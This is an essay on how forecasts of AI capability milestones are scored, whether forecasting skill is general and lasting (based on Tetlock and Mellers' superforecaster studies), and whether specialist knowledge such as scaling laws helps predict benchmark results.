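# Expert forecasts of AI capability milestones: who is accurate, and whether their skill lasts

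## How forecasts are scored and what AI milestone questions ask

An AI capability milestone is something an AI system can do, or a score it reaches on a test, stated precisely enough for people to forecast its date or probability. One example is an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Research on expert judgement, most of it about politics and economics, found that people's professional background had little relation to how accurately they forecast, and that modest differences in skill between people persisted. Enough forecasts about AI can now be checked to examine whether either finding holds for AI milestones.

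Regulators and companies already rely on forecasts of AI capabilities, and a safety plan built around a forecast date depends on the forecaster's accuracy. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a voluntary way of complying with part of the EU's AI Act, commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They may give the estimate as a probability distribution and may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has drafted a sample safety framework that includes such estimates. The signatories have also discussed merging their estimates into one industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Forecasts are also used in arguments about research spending. *The Returns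 to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses evidence from a forecasting tournament on how dangerous scientific progress might become.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who puts 80% on an event scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

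Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Lower scores are better, and the forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when q equals p. With a true chance of 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.20. Without squaring, the exaggerated forecast would score better, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.32 for the honest one.

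Statisticians call a score "proper" if stating one's real belief gives the best expected result. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), an introduction to scoring based on a mathematics department's football contests, points out that a winner-takes-all prize removes this incentive. A player in third place with a few matches left has a better chance of winning by exaggerating their probabilities. Public leaderboards of AI forecasters presumably create some of the same incentive to exaggerate.

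The main alternative is the logarithmic score: the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here higher is better and zero is perfect. The 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it does not. The two rules agree about most ordinary forecasts and part company at the extremes. Take an event that three people thought unlikely and that then happened:

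| Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.6 |
| 0% | 1.00 | minus infinity |

Under the Brier score the person who said 1% did hardly better than the person who said "impossible". Under the logarithmic score the gap between them is infinite. MacKay's formulas make the difference exact for small errors: under the Brier score an error of a given size costs the same anywhere on the scale, whereas under the logarithmic score its cost grows as 1/(p(1 − p)), which makes it about 25 times as expensive near 1% as near 50%. For a field with as many surprises as AI, the choice of rule can change who comes out ahead. (A practical warning: some writers, MacKay among them, flip the sign of the Brier score so that higher is better.)

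### Scoring a number

Many AI questions have a number for an answer, and there are two common ways to handle that.

One way to forecast a number is to divide its range into bins and put a probability on each. The prediction market question *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, on Manifold, has ten bins. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, and the question asks how many months that length takes to double. One snapshot of the prices put 18% on "under 3 months", 17% on "3.5 to 4 months" and 5% on "over 7 months". If the answer is 3.7 months, the forecast's score is the natural logarithm of 0.17, or −1.77.

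Plain bin scoring gives no credit for a near miss. A trader who put everything on "4 to 4.5 months" would score as badly as one who chose "over 7". The ranked probability score fixes this by treating each boundary between bins as a separate yes-or-no question (below 3 months? below 3.5?) and adding up the Brier scores. The first trader is then wrong at one boundary and the second at seven.

The other way is to ask for an interval, typically one that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. Wide intervals are more likely to contain it but are less informative, so a sensible scoring rule penalizes width. A standard rule for 80% intervals adds the width of the interval to ten times the distance by which the true value fell outside it, so lower scores are better. Cybench is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored) made of 40 problems from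 professional hacking contests, and the best result by the end of 2025 was 82%. An interval of 55–70% would have scored 15 + 10 × 12 = 135 points, a wide interval of 40–90% would have scored 50, and 75–85% would have scored 10.

### Calibration is not enough

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell more likely events from less likely ones. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes". Anna says 30% to all of them, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't indicate which events are more likely. Ben says 10% to fifty questions, five of which resolve "yes", and 50% to the other fifty, twenty-five of which do. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts separate the more likely events from the less likely ones.

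The Brier score registers the difference. MacKay sets out the standard way of splitting an average score into parts; with lower scores as better, it reads:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened. For both Anna and Ben, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Discrimination measures how much the actual frequency of events differed between the groups a forecaster sorted them into. (Statisticians usually call this term "resolution", but forecasters use that word for settling a question by its stated criteria.) Anna has a discrimination of zero and a score of 0.21, while Ben has a discrimination of 0.04 and a score of 0.17.

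Measuring calibration also takes many separate questions, even when many people answer each one. AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran a survey of forecasts for 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated how often respondents' 80% intervals contained the true value. The share was 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, 70.0% for Cybench, and 57.7% for the combined revenue of three AI companies. The average over all seven questions with intervals was about 77%, which looks close to the ideal 80%. But the 130 valid intervals on Cybench were all tested against one outcome, and if that outcome had been ten points lower, a different share of them would have contained it.

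### Comparing people who answered different questions

Raw scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. In MacKay's example, a forecaster who knows only how often it rains scores 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten and 0.25 where it rains on half of all days. (The article prints 0.5 for the second figure, but its own formula gives 0.25.) The forecaster is equally skilled in both places, and the first score is better only because rain is easier to predict there. AI questions also vary in difficulty. Whether a lab will announce a new model this quarter is easier to predict than the best score on a new benchmark.

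To adjust for differences in question difficulty, analysts can standardise scores within each question. They subtract the question's average score from each person's score and divide by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out the scores are. They then average each person's standardised scores over the questions that person answered. If higher scores are set to mean better forecasts, a result of +1 is one standard deviation better than the typical participant on the same questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, does something similar with its "peer score", on which 0 is average. ForecastBench, which measures how well AI systems forecast, also adjusts for difficulty. Epoch AI presents ForecastBench's results on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

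Standardising scores adjusts for question difficulty but has drawbacks. A standardised score is purely relative, so a forecaster can score well by beating a crowd that was badly wrong. It also depends on who else took part, so the same forecasts score higher among beginners than among specialists. When participants nearly all agreed, dividing by the tiny spread can turn a trivial difference into a large one.

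### Three kinds of AI question

**The best score on a benchmark by a date.** *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the AI Digest survey's questions, including "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, the median forecast was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. A variant of this question is about which model ranks first instead of what it scores. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) uses a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. The question specifies the web page and hour used to determine the result, and if models tie, the one that reached the score first wins.

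Some milestone questions are about when AI will first achieve something. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), forecasters predicted the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Date questions are slow to score. Until the event happens, its absence counts against forecasters who named early years but doesn't show which of the later forecasts are more accurate.

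**Whether a company will declare a risk threshold reached.** The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would report, by the end of 2025, a system at "High" or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, on the company's own scale from low to critical. The median forecast was 30%. The answer depends on a company's announcement about its own product, under rules that the company can change, as OpenAI did in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to rule the question ambiguous, but Epoch AI's account after the end of the year gives the answer as "Yes". The 30% forecast therefore received a Brier score of 0.49. It would have received 0.09 if the answer had been "No", and no score if the question had been ruled ambiguous. Eli Lifland made such rulings for the survey and had also chosen the scoring method. He kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard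 for that reason, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

### Who competes, and against what

Studies of AI forecasting mostly compare four groups. The first is domain experts, who are chosen for their professional or academic work in the field of the question. In the XPT, they typically came from university departments, research labs and think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. The second is superforecasters, who are chosen for high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The label goes back to a four-year contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes superforecasters as the top 2% of the volunteers, while *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts the share at 1.5% and stresses that the volunteers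 were self-selected. The comparison between experts and superforecasters is therefore uneven, because only the superforecasters were chosen for their forecasting record. The third group is members of the public.

The fourth source of forecasts is a baseline, a mechanical rule such as "nothing will change" or "the recent trend will continue". For FrontierMath, the no-change rule would have given 2%, which was far too low, but on slow-moving questions it can be hard to beat. A forecaster who scores worse than the baseline has added no accuracy.

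Real samples don't always fit these categories. Of the AI Digest survey's 421 respondents, 73% claimed some experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Many of them probably wouldn't count as experts by the XPT's standard.

A group's combined forecast should be judged separately from its members' individual forecasts, because averaging tends to improve the score. If one person says 60% and another 100%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0, an average of 0.08, while their joint forecast of 80% scores 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the joint forecast still beats their average score by 0.04. Under any convex score, such as the Brier score, the mean forecast always does at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. The median, which the AI Digest survey uses, usually helps too, but this isn't guaranteed. Comparing the median of forty superforecasters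 with the forecast of a single machine-learning professor would therefore reveal little about the individual skill of either kind of forecaster.

### Accuracy, persistence and stability

People who call a forecaster "consistent" may mean accuracy, persistence of skill, or stability. Accuracy is how well someone scored on one set of questions. Persistence of skill is how well that accuracy predicts their accuracy on a later set. Stability is how little their forecasts change as time passes and news comes in.

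None of these implies the others. A high place on one year's leaderboard shows accuracy, but persistence can't be judged until a second year's results exist. Someone who has answered "2040" every year for a decade has stable forecasts, but their accuracy is still unknown. Stability can even be a fault when relevant news arrives. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported 24% on FrontierMath, while the AI Digest survey was still open, and the forecasts jumped. According to Epoch AI, the median was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% too high after it. Later respondents forecast better because they had this news.

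There are three views on what the record of AI milestone forecasts should look like. Some people think forecasting skill is general, so those with the right habits of mind will beat specialists on AI as they did on geopolitics. *Asking Better Questions* takes a similar position, that mindset matters more than expertise. Others think AI rewards specialist knowledge, because someone who doesn't know how labs build and test their models can't tell an easy benchmark from a hard one. Sceptics of both views think nobody can develop or show skill at this task, because feedback is slow, the field keeps changing, and the tidy questions that tournaments can score don't resemble the messy situations people care about. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* makes this last complaint about tournaments in general.

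## The case that forecasting skill is general and lasting

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, built most of the case that forecasting skill is general. They argue that good forecasters share habits that work on almost any subject. These forecasters ask how often similar things have happened before, revise their estimates as news comes in, and use the probability scale consistently. Tetlock and Mellers think someone with these habits needs to know a subject only about as well as a careful newspaper reader does, and that a career in it adds little to their accuracy.

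### Specialists, outsiders and simple rules

Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, ran from the 1980s to the early 2000s. He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and collected about 82,000 probability estimates from them. They judged, for example, whether apartheid would end without violence or whether Mikhail Gorbachev would fall to a coup. Most of the forecasts were for one to five years ahead. The experts answered questions inside and outside their own fields, so Tetlock could compare a Soviet specialist's forecasts about the Soviet Union with those of, say, a Latin America specialist, and compare both with a mechanical rule.

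According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, the specialists struggled to do better than the outsiders, and also had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Base-rate extrapolation gives each outcome a probability equal to how often it happened in the past. Tetlock and his colleagues also complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The study did not show that experts were no better than chimps throwing darts. Even the publisher's blurb for Tetlock's own popular book with Gardner, *Superforecasting*, exaggerates by putting the average expert only slightly above random guesswork.

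The study supports a narrower claim, that among highly educated professionals, specialising in a question's topic added little accuracy on most topics. One exception came from a small long-range exercise in the same project, where specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The non-specialists in the study were experts in other fields, so their results don't show how ordinary members of the public would have done.

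Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope found a similar pattern among academics in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They ran an experiment in which online workers alternately pressed two keys under 15 different incentive schemes, and asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard the workers would work under each. Academic rank, citations, field and experience with such experiments had no relation to accuracy. As a group, the academics made smaller errors in their numerical predictions than students and online workers did, but they were no better at ranking the schemes.

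### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock and Mellers then entered the IARPA contest of 2011 to 2015 with a team called the Good Judgment Project. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team won by a wide margin every year. Thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012. IARPA chose the questions, so the researchers couldn't pick ones that suited their methods.

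At the end of each season, the project put its top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, in elite teams. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the next season. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports in its abstract that they stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that the elite teams also did significantly better than every other group.

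But in season two, promotion also gave superforecasters excellent teammates who shared news and asked good questions. Their continued success therefore reflects both their own ability and their teams' help, which is why Mellers describes superforecasters as partly discovered and partly created.

The project's randomised experiments separate these influences better. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some volunteers to a short training module in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams of about fifteen. The module taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy, and the benefit of teamwork appeared in all four seasons.

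The benefit of training now looks less certain, because teaching people to reason like good forecasters apparently doesn't reliably make them more accurate. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the contest data from seasons two to four to compare 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained newcomers used more statistical reasoning and wrote longer explanations, but their accuracy was practically the same (−0.12 against −0.13 on a standardised scale). In season two alone, they were more accurate by a third of a standard deviation, which is in line with the earlier result but not statistically significant in so small a sample.

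### What goes with accuracy

In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues looked for the traits and habits of accurate forecasters among 743 volunteers who stayed for the first two seasons. They left the elite teams out of the main analysis. The table shows each measure's correlation with accuracy, with signs flipped so that a positive number means better forecasts.

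| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question (updating) | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge, two tests combined | 0.22 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection test | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Updating has by far the strongest relationship with accuracy, partly because of how the contest was scored. Each person's score was averaged over the days a question was open, so anyone who updated a forecast after relevant news could improve their score for all the remaining days. When Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared while the other relationships remained strong. Much of what the contest rewarded was therefore diligence, which is still a general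 trait but can't help anyone in a survey that takes a single answer per question.

Knowledge mattered about as much as intelligence. The knowledge tests were true-or-false quizzes on current affairs, with items such as whether Armenia and Azerbaijan had formally settled their border dispute. A well-read amateur could do well on them, so the result is compatible with the view that forecasting skill is general. But even here, supporters of that view can't claim that knowing the subject is irrelevant, only that people can know enough without making a career of it.

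The cognitive tests are of practical interest because they take hours, while a track record takes months or years. The cognitive reflection test uses questions whose obvious answer is wrong, such as whether roses must be flowers if all flowers have petals and roses have petals. A correlation of 0.23 is modest, since it accounts for only about 5% of the differences between people. The link between pattern-puzzle scores and accuracy also weakened with practice, from a correlation of 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

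Larger batteries of cognitive tests may be better at identifying good forecasters. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure that chooses each person's next test based on their previous results. They report that the resulting scores were strongly related to forecasting performance in a second dataset of over 1,000 people. In their pilot study, which used a similar design, participants predicted future values of time series from economics, politics and entertainment. This task is fairly similar in form to predicting the best score on an AI benchmark, although a benchmark may have only a few past scores.

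### Less noise, or more information?

In a 2021 paper, Ville Satopää, Tetlock, Mellers and another colleague asked what superforecasters and trained teams were doing better. Their model splits forecasting error into three sources. Bias is consistent error in one direction, such as always overestimating the chance of change. Lack of information means that a person's forecasts don't differ enough between events that happen and events that don't. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, such as giving different probabilities to equivalent questions because of mood or wording.

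Noise reduces accuracy as much as bias of the same size. Suppose many events each have a 30% chance of happening, and a forecaster says 10% half the time and 50% the other half. Their average forecast is right, but each forecast is off by 0.2, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected Brier score. Someone who always says 50% gets the same penalty. Satopää and colleagues found that reducing noise consistently contributed to the gains from training, teamwork and grouping the top performers together.

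This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect forecasting skill to carry over to AI. Information about Syrian politics doesn't help a forecaster predict a score on a mathematics benchmark, but the habit of giving similar probabilities to similar cases should help with both. Research by Karvetski and colleagues is consistent with this. They had a language model score forecasters' written explanations for 60 reasoning patterns, none tied to a particular topic. The scores were much better at identifying poor forecasters than at distinguishing good ones from excellent ones. Signs of a poor forecaster included oversimplifying and giving a probability that didn't match the accompanying explanation. This evidence suggests that good forecasting consists largely of not making avoidable errors.

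Some evidence also supports the information account. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) models each forecaster as seeing part of the relevant evidence. Applied to 100 people from the Good Judgment Project, the model estimated that the 31 superforecasters generally had more information than the 36 people who worked alone. The superforecasters worked in teams, so some of their information may have come from colleagues. Either way, an advantage in information about world politics wouldn't carry over to AI unless the forecasters also read up on AI.

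If superforecasters' advantage comes mostly from less noisy forecasts, it should also be larger for individuals than for groups, because averaging experts' forecasts removes some of the noise that superforecasters avoid through discipline. Studies of AI forecasts often compare the medians of two large groups, which would then hide much of the difference between their members.

### How much of the skill lasts

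Mellers and colleagues standardised scores within each question and found a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88. This measure is near 1 if the people who do well on some questions also do well on the rest, and near 0 if success is luck. The researchers also identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when people had tried 15 questions on average. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' scores stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart.

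People who did well on questions about one region also tended to do well on questions about others, and the same held across short and long questions and across answer formats. For each of these groupings, a single underlying factor accounted for a large share of the differences between people. This is the most direct evidence that forecasting skill is general, although all the questions were about politics and economics.

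Karvetski and colleagues found that, among forecasters who took part in consecutive seasons, accuracy in one season correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.72, 0.68 and 0.71, an average of 0.70. But when they used the same past record to predict how well a single forecast would do against the crowd, the correlation was only 0.13.

Most of the gap comes from luck in single outcomes. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%, and one forecaster correctly says 10% while another says 20%. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the better forecaster wins by 0.03 Brier points (0.01 against 0.04). One time in ten it does happen, and the better forecaster loses by 0.17 (0.81 against 0.64). The better forecaster's average advantage is only 0.01, so a single question is almost no evidence of who is better. Over a hundred independent questions of this kind, the advantage adds up to 1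 point while luck typically moves the total by about 0.6, so a season's average measures skill better than one forecast does.

The figure of 0.70, however, doesn't measure accuracy alone. Karvetski and colleagues multiplied each person's standardised accuracy by the share of the season's questions that the person had answered. This sensibly treats unanswered questions as average performance, so someone can't get a high score from five lucky answers. But it also makes the score depend on participation. If everyone in a group were equally accurate, at 0.2 above average, someone who answered 90% of the questions every season would score 0.18 each time, and someone who answered 30% would score 0.06. The group's scores would correlate strongly from season to season even though nobody in it was more skilled than anybody else.

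Real participants do differ in accuracy, so this could be part of the explanation but not all of it. The paper's robustness checks vary the minimum number of questions a person must have answered (none, five or ten) but keep the weighting. The correlation rose substantially when the minimum went from none to five and hardly changed when it went from five to ten.

The earlier alpha of 0.88 allows a rough check that doesn't involve participation weights. It covers 199 questions, of which the average person answered 121, and that implies a correlation of around 0.05 between a person's scores on any two questions. If r is that correlation, then averages over two separate sets of k questions should correlate at

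kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.05, this gives 0.51 for people who answer 20 questions in each season and 0.76 for people who answer 60. Fairly active forecasters would therefore be expected to produce a figure of about 0.70 without any weighting. Steady participation may have raised the figure, but it probably doesn't account for most of it. These estimates assume that people's skill doesn't drift between seasons, so they are, if anything, too high.

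Lasting accuracy reflects a forecaster's work habits and teammates as well as their personal traits. Many volunteers kept the same working conditions from one year to the next, and those who had a team benefited from it in both years. Superforecasters got better teammates because of their past accuracy, which would strengthen the link between past and present scores in any sample that includes them.

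### Did volunteers really beat the professionals?

The most famous claim about the Good Judgment Project is that its volunteers beat professional intelligence analysts who could read classified material. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) repeats it, citing Good Judgment Inc., the project's commercial spin-off, and a 2015 paper by Goldstein and colleagues.

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced this claim in a 2022 review of studies that compare top forecasters with domain experts, and found it much weaker than its reputation. Goldstein and colleagues had compared the project's best method of combining forecasts with the analysts' prediction market. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, so at least part of the well-known margin came from the method of combining forecasts.

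That method averaged forecasts as odds, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It then pushed the result towards 0 or 100%, because people who each hold different evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. For instance, forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90% have odds of 2.33, 4 and 9, whose geometric mean is 4.38, or 81%. Squaring that mean, with 2 chosen as a simple exponent, gives 95%. According to Mellers, Tetlock and their co-authors, the full method beat a plain average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%. An organisation could apply the same method to its own experts.

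Leech and Yagudin's objection seems right, and it removes the best-known evidence for the case. It doesn't affect the evidence that skill persists, because that evidence compares volunteers with other volunteers. It also doesn't show that experts are better. Few studies have compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of specialists on many questions in the specialists' field, using the same method to combine each crowd's answers, so the claim that generalists forecast better than specialists is mostly unproven.

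Another problem is that the participants were highly selected. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project needed a university degree and had to complete about two hours of tests to join. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and they scored about as well as MIT students on the cognitive reflection test. Of the 1,593 people who began the first season, Mellers and colleagues analysed the 743 who stayed for both years and made at least 30 forecasts. Results from such a group can't establish that anyone with the right mindset can forecast. They may also understate how much intelligence matters, since nearly everyone in the sample was highly intelligent.

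The 0.70 figure also carries a possible financial conflict of interest. Christopher Karvetski, one of the two lead authors on the 2026 study that produced it, holds a position at Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts. The study has some protection against wishful analysis, because Karvetski and his coauthors registered their main hypotheses in advance, though they added the season-to-season correlations later. They also published the disappointing result on training, which a company that wanted to promote forecasting courses would have preferred to leave out.

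Promotional material has fewer safeguards. The blurb for *Superforecasting* says superforecasters are 60% more accurate than regular forecasters but doesn't say how this was measured. Samotsvety, a well-known forecasting team, publishes its own track record, which *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on the limits of prediction, calls "something of an advertisement". On the essay's home-made scale, professional superforecasters score 35. Samotsvety's published statistics suggest a score of 50, but a reviewer of the essay thought 40 was more realistic for real-world conditions. The essay acknowledges that these scores are partly guesswork, and using 40 instead of 50 cuts the team's apparent lead from 15 points to 5.

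### What the view predicts for AI questions

The view that forecasting skill is general can be tested on resolved AI questions in several ways. If it is right, superforecasters should do at least as well as AI researchers when both groups answer the same questions at the same time and have the same chance to revise. Among the researchers, seniority and citations shouldn't predict accuracy. Scores on a short quiz about recent AI developments should correlate with accuracy at perhaps 0.2, since current-affairs quizzes did about that well in geopolitics. People with good records on geopolitical questions should also do better than average on AI questions, and checking this would test generality more directly than any comparison between professions.

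The view also implies that people who do well in one year's AI survey will tend to do well in the next. With ten questions a year, the formula above gives a correlation of about 0.3, well below 0.70. The true figure would be lower still if the questions' outcomes tend to be correlated, as they might when one strong new model raises scores on several benchmarks at once. Frequent updating was the best predictor of accuracy in the geopolitical contest, but it can't help forecasters in a survey that takes only one answer per question.

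If AI specialists clearly and repeatedly beat outsiders on short-range benchmark questions, that would count heavily against the view that forecasting skill is general. A tie would be harder to interpret. It would match what Tetlock found for political experts and outsiders, but it would also be expected if neither group had any skill at predicting AI. Only a comparison with a mechanical baseline could distinguish these two explanations.

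## The case that AI milestones reward specialist knowledge

According to the opposing view, specialist knowledge helps in forecasting AI milestones because much of the evidence about next year's models is in technical papers that few generalists read, or inside the companies training those models. By contrast, a careful newspaper reader can learn most of what outsiders know about a foreign election.

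### How specialist knowledge could help

An employee of an AI company may know which models it is training, roughly when it will release them and how well early versions score. OpenAI staff who saw o3's FrontierMath result before the announcement had a much better starting point for their forecasts than everyone else. Outsiders often lack even basic facts, such as how much calculation went into training a model (its training compute). *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) reports that estimates of training compute are missing for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed 2026 release in its sample. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, so outsiders have very little data on how time horizon depends on compute.

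Specialists also know about scaling laws, equations that relate a model's performance to its training compute. Where such a law holds, a developer can train several small models and use the results to estimate how well a larger one will perform.

Knowing what is in a benchmark also helps. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems, scored so that 1 matches a human expert. The highest achievable scores on these problems average about 1.82, but Epoch AI found that some respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast more than that. Some people underestimated progress on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, because language models handled images badly. Few people seem to have known at the time that a model can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen.

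Finally, specialists may be quicker to abandon "no change" as a starting point. Besides FrontierMath, that assumption would have failed badly on other benchmarks in 2025. The best Cybench score rose from 35% to 82%, and the best OSWorld score from 24.5% to 72.6%. Some respondents with low Cybench forecasts cited the benchmark's difficulty and didn't extrapolate from its past scores. This advantage is probably the easiest for generalists to acquire, since looking up a trend doesn't require specialist knowledge. Trends can also mislead, however. Many respondents expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in 2025, in line with earlier growth, but it grew almost fivefold.

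### Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller models

The best-known success of a technical forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. The predictions came from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI fitted this equation to their results, where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants:

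−(average log of the pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Suppose a model with a thousandth of the final compute has a pass rate of about 14%, so the negative natural log of its pass rate is 2.0. If that value falls by 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, it will be 2.0 × 0.7³ = 0.69 after three such increases, which gives a forecast pass rate of about 50%.

OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and published a graph for the third-easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. These results are impressive, but OpenAI graded its own forecast and left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models provide little evidence about problems they almost never solve, because very low pass rates are hard to estimate. OpenAI also describes a reasoning task on which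 larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern, so extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

Later studies differ on how often such forecasts work. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a similar equation to models trained at Apple, then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks, their average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on a set of school mathematics problems. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend.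 Details of the set-up also mattered, since one commonsense quiz produced a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in another.

These results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the training recipe, extrapolated a short way and fitted their curve only to models that scored at least five points above chance. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) also suggests that accuracy depends on how far the forecast extrapolates. In its test on one model family and one benchmark, forecasts were useful when the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, and unreliable below that.

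A developer predicting its own next model is therefore in a good position, provided the model resembles its predecessors and the benchmark isn't too hard for its small models. But milestone questions are usually about the best score by any company, on a benchmark that is difficult for current models, perhaps after a change in how companies train them. Such a change happened in late 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, notes that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A scaling law based on ordinary training compute would have missed their gains.

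### A public forecast of agent benchmarks

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) made the kind of technical forecast that milestone questions ask for. It predicted January 2026 scores on three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

Their method first uses a straight line to estimate a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, from its release date. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score. When the researchers tested the method on older benchmarks, its typical error for frontier models was 9.5 percentage points using release dates, which anyone can look up, and 19.7 using training compute instead. They had few models to test it on, and some test periods lasted only two months.

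They made separate forecasts for models in simple software set-ups and in the best set-ups available. Knowing to separate the two is a good example of specialist knowledge, because the same Claude model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple set-up and 62.2% in the best public one. The table compares their forecasts for the best set-ups with the AI Digest survey's median and the results at the end of 2025. For RE-Bench, they had enough data for only a single, more cautious forecast.

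| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Like the survey, the model forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified and much too low a score on Cybench, though it was slightly closer on both. Its forecast for RE-Bench was far too low. It predicted that AI would match the human experts around December 2026, but AI passed their score by the end of 2025 (on the five of the seven problems that counted towards the result).

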